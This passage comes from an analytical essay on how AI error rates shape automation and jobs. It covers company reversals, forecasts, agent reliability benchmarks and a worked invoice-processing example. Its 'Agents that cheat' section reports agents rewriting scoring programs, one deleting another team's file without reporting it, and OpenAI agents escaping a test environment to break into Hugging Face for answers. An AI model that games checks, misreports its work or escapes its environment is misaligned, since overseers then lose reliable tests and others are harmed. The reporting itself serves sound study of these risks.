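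The chatbot's share of the work kept growing after this supposed retreat. In November 2025 Klarna said that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The chatbot's errors preserved some work for freelancers, but Klarna's own staff has shrunk from 7,000 to 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Customer Experience Dive reports that he now describes human help as a "VIP experience" and leaves the easy questions to AI.

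AI errors probably had little to do with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of its job cuts. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff said their workloads were rising, and their union took the bank to a workplace tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Information Age reported that the bank then admitted an "error". The bank blamed an assessment that had not considered all relevant business needs, and let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles or leaving, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

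Judging by its own figure of 2,000 calls a week, the bank seems to have tried to cut too many jobs. If an employee answers 40 calls a day, that is the work of ten people, not 45, so even a bot that answered every call perfectly would have left the bank short of staff. Without the union, the bank might have cut the jobs anyway and let customers wait longer. It is still expanding its use of AI, taking another AI agent beyond its retail business, according to a 2026 headline alongside iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*.

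### Ford's grey beards

Ford made the clearest reversal of 2026. In June it said that it had relied too heavily on automated quality control and had spent three years adding 350 experienced engineers to repair the damage. Stan (2026) reports in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that many veteran employees had left before anyone could build their knowledge into the new systems. As a result, the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws.

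Retellings have simplified the story. The 350 include new recruits and promoted staff as well as returning employees, and Charles Poon, Ford's vice president for hardware engineering, was vague about why the veterans had left. Ford also kept the software. *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) reports that the engineers rebuilt it to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line. In a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. Its chief executive said the company had saved hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls.

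This fits the earlier calculation about expensive mistakes. A design flaw may go unnoticed until thousands of cars are on the road, and recalling them can cost far more than employing the engineer who would have spotted it.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, notes that companies do not always publicise them. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision.

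In a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain by SHL, a company that sells employment tests, 16% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Among the Americans it was 19%, which would be about 30 million people if it held for all workers in the United States. Bussewitz describes job cuts linked to AI as affecting tens of thousands of people, so many of the respondents must have meant something milder, such as losing one task and later getting it back.

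### Ten forecasts

The reversals involve decisions by single companies, while the forecasts in translation, radiology, driving and coding were mostly about whole occupations or technologies. Sceptics about AI made all ten of those forecasts in this table.

| Forecast | Claim | Machine's errors | Deployment | Jobs | Were errors the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No computer alone will match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future | Far above a translator's for decades | Mostly for readers who wanted the gist | Translators kept most paid work for decades | Yes, until about 2010 |
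| ALPAC, 1966 | No useful unedited translation of general scientific text soon | Too high for most readers | Very limited for about 20 years | Little effect | Yes, along with translators' low pay |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Computers are unlikely to manage a left turn across traffic | Now well below human drivers' at intersections | Public driverless taxis since 2020 | Small losses among taxi drivers | Yes, until about 2020, and still for most trucks |
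| US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2006–16 outlook | Poor quality makes technology unlikely to reduce translators' jobs | Stayed above a translator's | Spread quickly after 2010 | Grew, but 28,000 more might have appeared | Mostly no; demand kept jobs growing |
| Shladover, 2016 | Cars that drive themselves everywhere will arrive in 2075 | Still too high for every road and all weather | Limited areas only | No forecast | Yes, so far |
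| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with a free choice of stops, even in a limited area, before 2032 | Low enough when remote staff help | San Francisco by 2024 | No forecast | No, if remote help counts |
| Langlotz, 2019 | Radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't | Higher at unfamiliar hospitals | Almost all assistive | Grew | Partly; breadth and demand mattered more |
| Funk and Smith, 2021 | AI performs too poorly for radiologists to adopt it quickly | High then, much lower now for breast screening | 48% of radiologists by 2024 | Grew | Partly; demand and payment rules mattered more |
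| Meyer, 2025 | Serious software will still need programmers because AI's mistakes are convincing | Many remain, but tests catch a lot | Most new code at Google and Anthropic | Fewer young developers, steady work for older ones | Partly |
| Karpathy, 2025 | About ten years until coding agents can work like employees | Agents still need supervision | Most of Karpathy's own coding within months | No forecast | Too early to say |

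Some of these forecasts were right for a time, sometimes for decades. A translator who started work in 1966 and trusted ALPAC's forecast could have had a full career before machines took over much of the work. Shladover's forecast has also held so far, but it has another 49 years to run.

Others were wrong outright. Bar-Hillel went too far in 1962 when he wrote that machines would never approach a translator's quality. Levy and Murnane were wrong about the left turn, and Brooks was wrong about the San Francisco taxis if driving with remote help counts. Each identified a real difficulty but assumed there was only one way past it, and engineers found another. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia that someone had compiled, Levy and Murnane thought a programmer would have to write down the rules of driving, and Brooks had in mind a car that drove without any human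 help.

The bureau's early forecast for translators was right about jobs, but for the wrong reason. Trade and immigration kept the profession growing, even though flawed machine translation was already slowing that growth. People who expected AI's mistakes to save radiologists' jobs were similarly right for the wrong reason. If demand for scans had been flat, a hospital could have used imperfect software to manage with fewer radiologists.

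These cases are too few to establish a general rule. Forecasts about the same occupation mostly succeed or fail together, so ten forecasts in four occupations provide closer to four independent cases than ten. The occupations are unusual because people argued about them for years and left written predictions. The five reversals made the news because something went wrong. Occupations that AI took over without a public argument are missing, and so are companies that tried a bad tool for a month and quietly dropped it. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, so with only nine cases, a combination could easily fit perfectly by chance.

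### What separated the successes from the failures?

Errors don't always protect jobs best where a mistake does the most harm. They have protected jobs in court interpreting and freight trucking, where mistakes can be serious. But Waymo's cars carry passengers in traffic, where a mistake can kill, while McDonald's dropped automated drive-through ordering over errors as minor as unwanted sweet tea.

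The harm from a mistake is a better guide to whether errors will block automation when it is compared with the labour the machine saves between mistakes. Waymo has one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, or about 100,000 hours of driving at 15 miles an hour. If a driver earns $20 an hour, the company saves $2 million in wages for each injury crash, before paying for the cars and remote staff. The drive-through system saved perhaps $2.50 in wages for every ten orders, and one mistake in those ten could cost twice that.

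The cases also divide fairly well by how easy the machine's work was to check. Programmers can test code in seconds, and within two years AI was writing most of the code at some companies. Translators lost work once correcting a machine's draft became quicker than starting from scratch. By contrast, a doctor who checked Watson's advice had to do much of the thinking that Watson was supposed to save. Radiologists with the old mammogram software had to investigate every false alarm. Ford had to judge a design by how the car performed after customers bought it.

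Driving does not fit this pattern, because driverless taxis work even though nobody can review a car's decision to turn before it turns. Waymo relied instead on restricted scope and remote assistance. The retinal software IDx-DR rejects poor photographs, Klarna's chatbot leaves complicated questions to people, and ArchIQ passes some orders to the crew. These systems can all avoid or hand over a good share of the cases they would get wrong.

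However, restricting AI to a narrow task did not always allow it to work without a person. Aurora put a person back in the cab even though its trucks drove only between two depots. American hospitals could limit AI to low-risk mammograms, as Mitchell Katz in New York wants to, but the law still requires a radiologist.

Whether a system performed better or worse than people was a poor guide to whether it would reduce their jobs. Google Translate was much worse than a human translator in 2010 but still reduced the number of translators' jobs. CheXNet was better than a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017, but there is no sign that any of them lost a job because of it. Comparisons with people seem to matter most when a regulator or the public has to give permission, as with driverless cars. They also matter when the alternative is no service at all, as with hotel reviews that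 nobody would have paid to translate and diabetics who would have missed their eye examination.

Liability could slow automation or speed it up. Malpractice insurers refused to cover AI readings, which helped keep radiologists in charge. But a company that controls how its machine works may be willing to pay for the mistakes, as the makers of IDx-DR are and as Waymo must be to run taxis. Translation agencies had even less reason to hesitate to automate, because they passed the cost of fixing errors on to freelancers paid at lower rates.

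These conditions help explain whether a machine took over a task. How many people kept their jobs depended more on how much of the job that task made up and how much demand grew. Interpreting images took 36% of hospital radiologists' time, while producing written text is nearly all of a translator's job. In Sweden, AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%, so 79% more women would have to be screened to give radiologists as much reading as before. That is a large rise, but scans per American rose by 60% in the eight years when hospitals switched to digital images. Where five translators can do the work of seven by correcting machine output, the number of words would have to grow by 40% to keep all seven employed. The US translation industry's revenue grew by only about 10% between 2012 and 2021, but prices fell, so the number of words must have grown faster.

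Taxi drivers and young programmers are exceptions. Driving is almost all of a taxi driver's job, but taxi drivers have lost little work nationally because Waymo has so few cars. Young programmers have lost jobs, partly for reasons unrelated to AI, even though demand in their industry is growing.

The reversals mostly support the pattern for checking and restricted scope. Klarna kept its chatbot but gave difficult cases to people, and McDonald's returned with a system that had more ways to catch mistakes. Watson for Oncology had no easy way to check its advice and no obvious group of simpler cases to handle, and it was the only product here that did not recover. The Commonwealth Bank does not fit the pattern, because its mistake was about staffing and the union forced it to reverse course.

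### Were the optimists any better?

People who expected AI to replace workers soon were usually wrong about the date. Funk and Smith quote a 1970 prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Elon Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis and Matt Welsh's prediction of the end of programming did not come true on time either.

| Optimistic forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait |
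|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 5 years | 8 years, in one metropolitan area |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | 1 year for pneumonia on one set of X-rays; over 10 years for scans in general |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of the code | 3 to 6 months | 14 to 18 months at Anthropic; longer elsewhere |

A forecast can be this late and still be right about the direction. Brin's was three years late for the first city and Amodei's about a year late for his own company, whereas Bar-Hillel's "never" and Levy and Murnane's claim about left turns were wrong about what machines could do at all. Sceptics can also dismiss a forecast too early. In 2021 Funk and Smith listed Ray Kurzweil's 2014 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 among AI's overblown promises. That forecast had eight years left then and has three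 now, and it looks much less foolish than it did.

The optimists mostly underestimated how much work remained after a machine's first impressive result. Hinton was right that software would soon beat radiologists on a particular test, but the software then had to work with another hospital's scanner, cover thousands of rarer conditions and satisfy regulators and insurers. McKinsey made a similar mistake with Watson when it assumed that success in one setting predicted savings in another.

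The sceptics mostly overestimated how good a machine had to be. They compared it with a skilled person working alone on every kind of case, but employers often needed much less. An agency could pay someone to fix a rough machine translation, a driverless taxi company could avoid snow, and a programmer could rerun the tests.

Both sides tended to assume that the accuracy of the software would determine how many people kept their jobs. Hinton expected accurate software to make radiologists unnecessary, and the bureau thought translators' jobs were safe because translation software was inaccurate. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up one of the best-paid careers in medicine, while anyone who studied languages because of the bureau's 2010 outlook would have become a translator just as machine translation began to slow the profession's growth.

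## How reliable are AI agents now, and how fast is that changing?

Both sceptics and optimists have based their arguments on how often machines fail. For today's AI agents, the usual evidence is the average share of tasks that a model completes on one attempt. This average doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. To find out, researchers run each task several times and compare the chance that the agent succeeds at least once with the chance that it succeeds every time.

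If an agent succeeds on each try with probability *p*, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and every time with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent with a 90% chance at every task has a 99.99% chance of completing a given task at least once in four tries, but only a 66% chance of completing it all four times. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the other scores 90% on both measures. A wide gap between the measures is therefore a sign that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails the same task.

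The relevant measure depends on the work. A mathematician can run an agent 100 times and keep the one proof that a proof checker accepts, so a single success is enough. An agent that changes airline bookings gets one try with each customer.

### Twelve measures over two years

The most detailed study of agents' reliability comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues turned their four parts of reliability into twelve measures.

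| Part of reliability | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when its tools fail, when data formats change and when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right, and a score that combines the two |
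| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline customer service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds.

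Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another AI model to check the records for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and very little on GAIA, perhaps because agents can make more kinds of mistakes in open-ended web research.

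Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but some still did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation in customer service was getting an amount of money wrong. Results still varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more.

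The findings on confidence bear most directly on the cost of checking agents' work. Newer models are much better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become better at identifying which tasks they got wrong, and some of the latest are worse. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on each. Its confidence matches its success rate, but a firm would still have to check all 100 tasks to find the 30 failures. If the agent were less confident about exactly those 30, the firm could check only those.

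Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, with no sign that the answer was doubtful. The airline refused him the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

### What the consistency score rewards

The consistency score for a task, (2*p* − 1)², has only three possible values when an agent attempts the task five times.

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score |
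|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. If the old version of an agent never completed a task and the new version completes it in three runs out of five, the score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04.

This can make progress look like decline. An agent that always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four would score 1. A successor that completes each task 90% of the time would score 0.64. The successor makes a quarter as many mistakes, though they are harder to plan around.

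Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy to find out whether agents were becoming more dependable and not just more capable. But higher accuracy means fewer mistakes by definition, so their result doesn't mean that employers saw as many mistakes in 2026 as in 2024.

The overall score also had limited room to rise. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum. One third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which may matter to an auditor but not to a customer who receives the right refund. The individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

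### How long a task can an agent finish?

Time horizons describe an AI agent's reliability by task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

METR uses more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and timed them. It runs each model on each task six times, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

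A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in that time, so the horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

The estimates for three models, as they stood in late February 2026, show how much the horizons have grown.

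| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes |

In about three years, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate (the 50% horizon) grew roughly 200-fold, and the 80% horizon grew roughly 100-fold. The tasks agents can complete with an 80% success rate are much shorter, but their length has grown almost as quickly.

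These figures are imprecise. In March, METR corrected a calculation mistake that affected its estimates, and the margins of error are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data in October, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, with a range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

The measure also has too few long tasks for the most capable models. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, this was still the last update logged on METR's page in October, so the published horizons don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

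METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. An earlier review of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Extrapolating from the 50% and 80% horizons, METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace.

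METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

### A half-life for success

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for estimating the missing horizons. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, so the risk of failure compounds as tasks get longer. If the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

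The longest task an agent can complete with success rate *s* is *h* × log₂(1/*s*), where *h* is the agent's half-life. The last column of this table is calculated from a half-life of 14.5 hours.

| Required success rate | Length of task, as a share of *h* | If *h* is 14.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | About 1/3 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
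| 99% | About 1/70 | 13 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 75 seconds |

An agent that sometimes completes two days' work might therefore be 99% reliable only on jobs of about a quarter of an hour. The model also ties reliability closely to capability. On a task whose length *t* is much shorter than the half-life *h*, the failure rate is about 0.69*t*/*h*, so a half-life ten times longer adds one nine of reliability, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

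Ord's model overestimates how reliable agents are on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, more than four times the published estimate of 63 minutes. For GPT-4 it predicts about 77 seconds, compared with the published 37. The test is imperfect because the published 80% horizons also come from a fitted curve and would have been different if METR had chosen another type of curve.

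METR's account of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, allows a more direct test. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If only task length mattered, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on each of these tasks, and more than 90% of them would have had mixed results over six runs.

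So tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, which would explain why the model overestimates the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half its tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 20 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about 90 minutes. The 50% horizon is then 4.5 times the 80% horizon, whereas the model predicts three times.

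The same example shows how the model can underestimate success on long tasks. The agent would complete about 25% of eight-hour tasks, nearly all of them the kind it is good at, while an agent with a single half-life of 90 minutes would complete only 2.5%. Ord's formula is useful for showing how sharply the length of task an agent can reliably complete falls as the required success rate rises, but the exact fractions are unreliable.

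The GPT-5 results are good news for employers, who can test an agent on recurring types of work and hand over the types it always completes.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

METR's tasks test how far an agent can get. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the latest models can be trusted to answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

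The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that at least one of a panel of older models got wrong, and kept those that at least three of four people answered correctly. They wrote variations on each question, for example by changing names or rearranging a picture. The final test has 136 sets of four questions, or 544 in all. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools such as web search, and another AI model graded the answers.

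The researchers used the six answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

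The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. Part of the drop is expected, because each extra try is another chance to make a mistake. If the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions it can't answer. It is consistent enough to answer 97.5% of questions correctly four times out of four, almost the same as its score on one try.

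Weaker models are more erratic. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets 84% of questions right at least once in four tries, but only 53% right all four times. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure comes from questions a model never gets right, and the rest from questions it gets right only sometimes.

People got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the five best models did on one try. The selection of questions raised the human score, because the researchers removed the ones people found hardest, but it also lowered the models' scores, because they kept only questions that some model had got wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the original questions, so there is no human baseline for 16 correct answers in a row. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each answer would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time if the mistakes were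 random, although people who have worked out an answer once will usually repeat it.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or following an arrow to the wrong place. Letting a model reason for longer, which takes more computing time, made it much more reliable on text and symbols but barely helped with pictures. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the 16-answer score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures.

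These failures are hard to guard against because of their pattern. A model that fails at one question usually answers the other three in the set correctly, so testing an agent on similar tasks may not reveal the one it will get wrong. Different models also tend to fail at the same question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed at the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 in total. If a company uses a second model to check the first, both may make the same mistake.

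### Work that a computer can't grade

Most office work differs greatly from answering short questions with one right answer. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

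In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones from both companies. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings.

These percentages measure the average share of available marks earned, not the success rate. A research plan can earn 82% of the marks and still omit the one point that makes it worth carrying out, so the average can be high even if no piece of work is finished. The sample is also small and comes from one unusual employer, but it tests something that automatic scoring misses. For comparison, one of the group's researchers, Anson Ho, made an earlier attempt to hand over his own tasks to AI in February. It failed at all of them,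 though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

The ranking also differs from that of Humanity's First Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 and Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth. On Epoch AI's tasks, Fable was well ahead. Dependability on easy questions is evidently a poor guide to which model does better research work.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, for example by altering the program that scores its work or reaching a goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted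 a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of the models also took Humanity's First Exam, so readers can compare their cheating with their dependability on easy questions. The figures for Claude and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

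| Model | Correct on all 16 easy answers | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Among the three Google models, the more dependable ones cheat less. The relationship is much weaker across companies. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is far less dependable than Gemini 4 Neon on easy questions but cheats about half as often. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as how capable they are.

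Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so an office that uses the same models should not expect the same rates of cheating. Even a low rate is a problem, though, because cheating defeats automated tests, the cheapest way to check code. These tests catch most accidental mistakes, but an agent that rewrites them will pass. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon, which is one reason each evaluation takes at least a week or two.

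Cheating on small tasks may also be a warning about larger ones, as Cawley's (2026) headline suggests: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

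### A separate problem, or a delay?

Some researchers think reliability is a separate problem from capability and will take longer to solve. In that case, companies could keep releasing more capable models that are no more reliable. Others expect reliability to follow capability after a delay, which would make today's erratic performance on a hard task a stage that models pass through before they master it.

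The Princeton study is the best evidence that reliability is a separate problem from capability. Its authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect automation to be slow. They address the objection that a capable enough model would also be reliable. They accept it only for models that are almost perfectly accurate, and say agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

If an agent's average success rate is *A*, their formula implies that its consistency score can't be lower than (2*A* − 1)². That minimum is only 0.25 when the agent succeeds at 75% of tasks, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so only a nearly perfect agent is guaranteed to be highly consistent. Consistency can therefore stay flat for years while accuracy climbs from 50% to 75%, then rise quickly as the minimum forces it up. You would expect flat scores up to mid-2026 if reliability is a separate problem from accuracy, but also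 if it improves later than accuracy does.

The newer results better support the view that errors delay automation than the view that they block it, at least for tasks with a clear right answer. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the error rate on one try in Humanity's First Exam roughly halved, from 14.3% to 6.6%, as did the failure rate on 16 answers, from 50.3% to 26.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model, is also the most consistent.

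METR's horizons give a rough idea of how long the delay is. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew tenfold about every 15 months. At that average pace, it would have taken about 17 months to grow from 63 minutes to 14.5 hours, so models could do hour-long tasks half the time well over a year before they could do them four times in five. The true delay was probably somewhat shorter, because growth sped up towards the end of the period. If Ord's model were exact, each further nine of reliability on a short task would take another 15 months at the same pace, but nobody has measured horizons at 99% to check.

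The case for treating reliability as a separate problem from capability is stronger where success depends on more than getting the answer right. Up to mid-2026, models had become much more accurate on GAIA without becoming better at identifying their own failures. Rates of cheating differ greatly between models of similar ability. Epoch AI's graders found weaknesses in judgement that repeated runs would not reveal, since a model can produce the same unoriginal plan every time. Companies can make progress on each of these problems, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently have on cheating, but they have to work on them directly instead of expecting them to disappear with the next model.

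## How should a forecaster use today's error rates?

Published tests of AI agents don't measure how often an agent would make mistakes in a given job at a given employer, so a forecaster has to start from the job. Invoice processing is a good example because many offices do it and an accountant can usually tell whether a payment was right. The company and figures below are invented.

A company receives 20,000 invoices a month. Twelve clerks match each one to an order and enter the amount, the supplier's bank account and the budget to charge. An approver then spends a minute reviewing each invoice before the company pays it. The company is considering software that gets 5% of invoices wrong.

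### What error rate does the job need?

Some of the company's payments are already wrong, even if a manager insists that every payment must be right. The clerks make a mistake on 1% of invoices and the approvers catch 95% of those mistakes, so 0.05% of payments, or ten a month, go out with an error.

If the software replaced both the clerks and the approvers, it would need an error rate of 0.05% to do as well. If the approvers stayed and caught the same share of its mistakes, a rate 20 times as high, 1%, would be enough.

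The company also needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake. Charging an invoice to the wrong budget wastes a few minutes, while paying a fake invoice can lose the whole amount.

### Testing the clerks and the software

Complaints are a poor guide to the clerks' error rate, since a supplier who has been paid twice has little reason to mention it. A better method is to give the clerks and the software the same 2,000 recent invoices, chosen at random and including the bad scans. An accountant can then check the results without knowing which came from the software. If the clerks made 20 mistakes, an error rate of 1%, their true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

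The software also needs a trial on live invoices, because old invoices don't include new suppliers. During the trial, it would work alongside the clerks but be unable to make payments. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to real use. They also recommend repeating the tests later, because companies change their databases and file formats.

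### Checking and scope

Suppose that for each invoice, a clerk's work costs $2.50, a minute of an approver's time costs 50 cents, and the software costs 20 cents. Fixing a mistake the approver catches costs $5, and a wrong payment costs $200. Each invoice then costs $3.15 under the present arrangement, $1.44 with the software and an approver, and $10.20 with the software alone. The company could save more than half by replacing the clerks with software now and keeping the approvers, if it accepted 50 wrong payments a month instead of ten. Paying approvers would save money until the software's error rate fell to about 0.27%.

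Restricting the software's scope could let it work alone much sooner. Suppose 60% of the invoices are simple ones, which arrive electronically from regular suppliers and match an order exactly. The software gets 0.05% of these wrong and about 12.4% of the others, for an average of 5%. It could already pay the simple invoices with nobody checking. If a clerk takes three minutes over a simple invoice and eight over a difficult one, the clerks would lose 36% of their work, and eight of them could do the rest.

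The company should confirm the 0.05% error rate before relying on it. At that rate, the software would make about six mistakes in a month with 12,000 simple invoices, and six mistakes would be consistent with a true rate between 0.02% and 0.11%.

### From an error rate to a date

Going from 5% errors to 0.05% is a hundredfold reduction, or about 6.6 halvings. How long a company must wait depends on how fast the error rate falls and which target it chooses.

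| What the software has to achieve | Error rate | Months, if errors halve every 6 months | Months, if errors halve every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match today's results with an approver | 1% | 14 | 28 |
| Make approvers cost more than they save | 0.27% | 25 | 51 |
| Match today's results without an approver | 0.05% | 40 | 80 |

Starting from December 2026, the software would reach the strictest target in April 2030 at the faster pace and in August 2033 at the slower one. If the approvers caught only 80% of the software's mistakes, it would need an error rate of 0.25% instead of 1% to match today's results, which would take another year at the faster pace.

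Deployment and employment need their own dates. The company could start with the simple invoices long before the software reaches any of these targets on the full mix. It could also wait for years because of an old accounting system or a cautious auditor. Jobs might go later still if the company simply doesn't replace clerks who leave. A forecaster who thought both paces equally likely might write:

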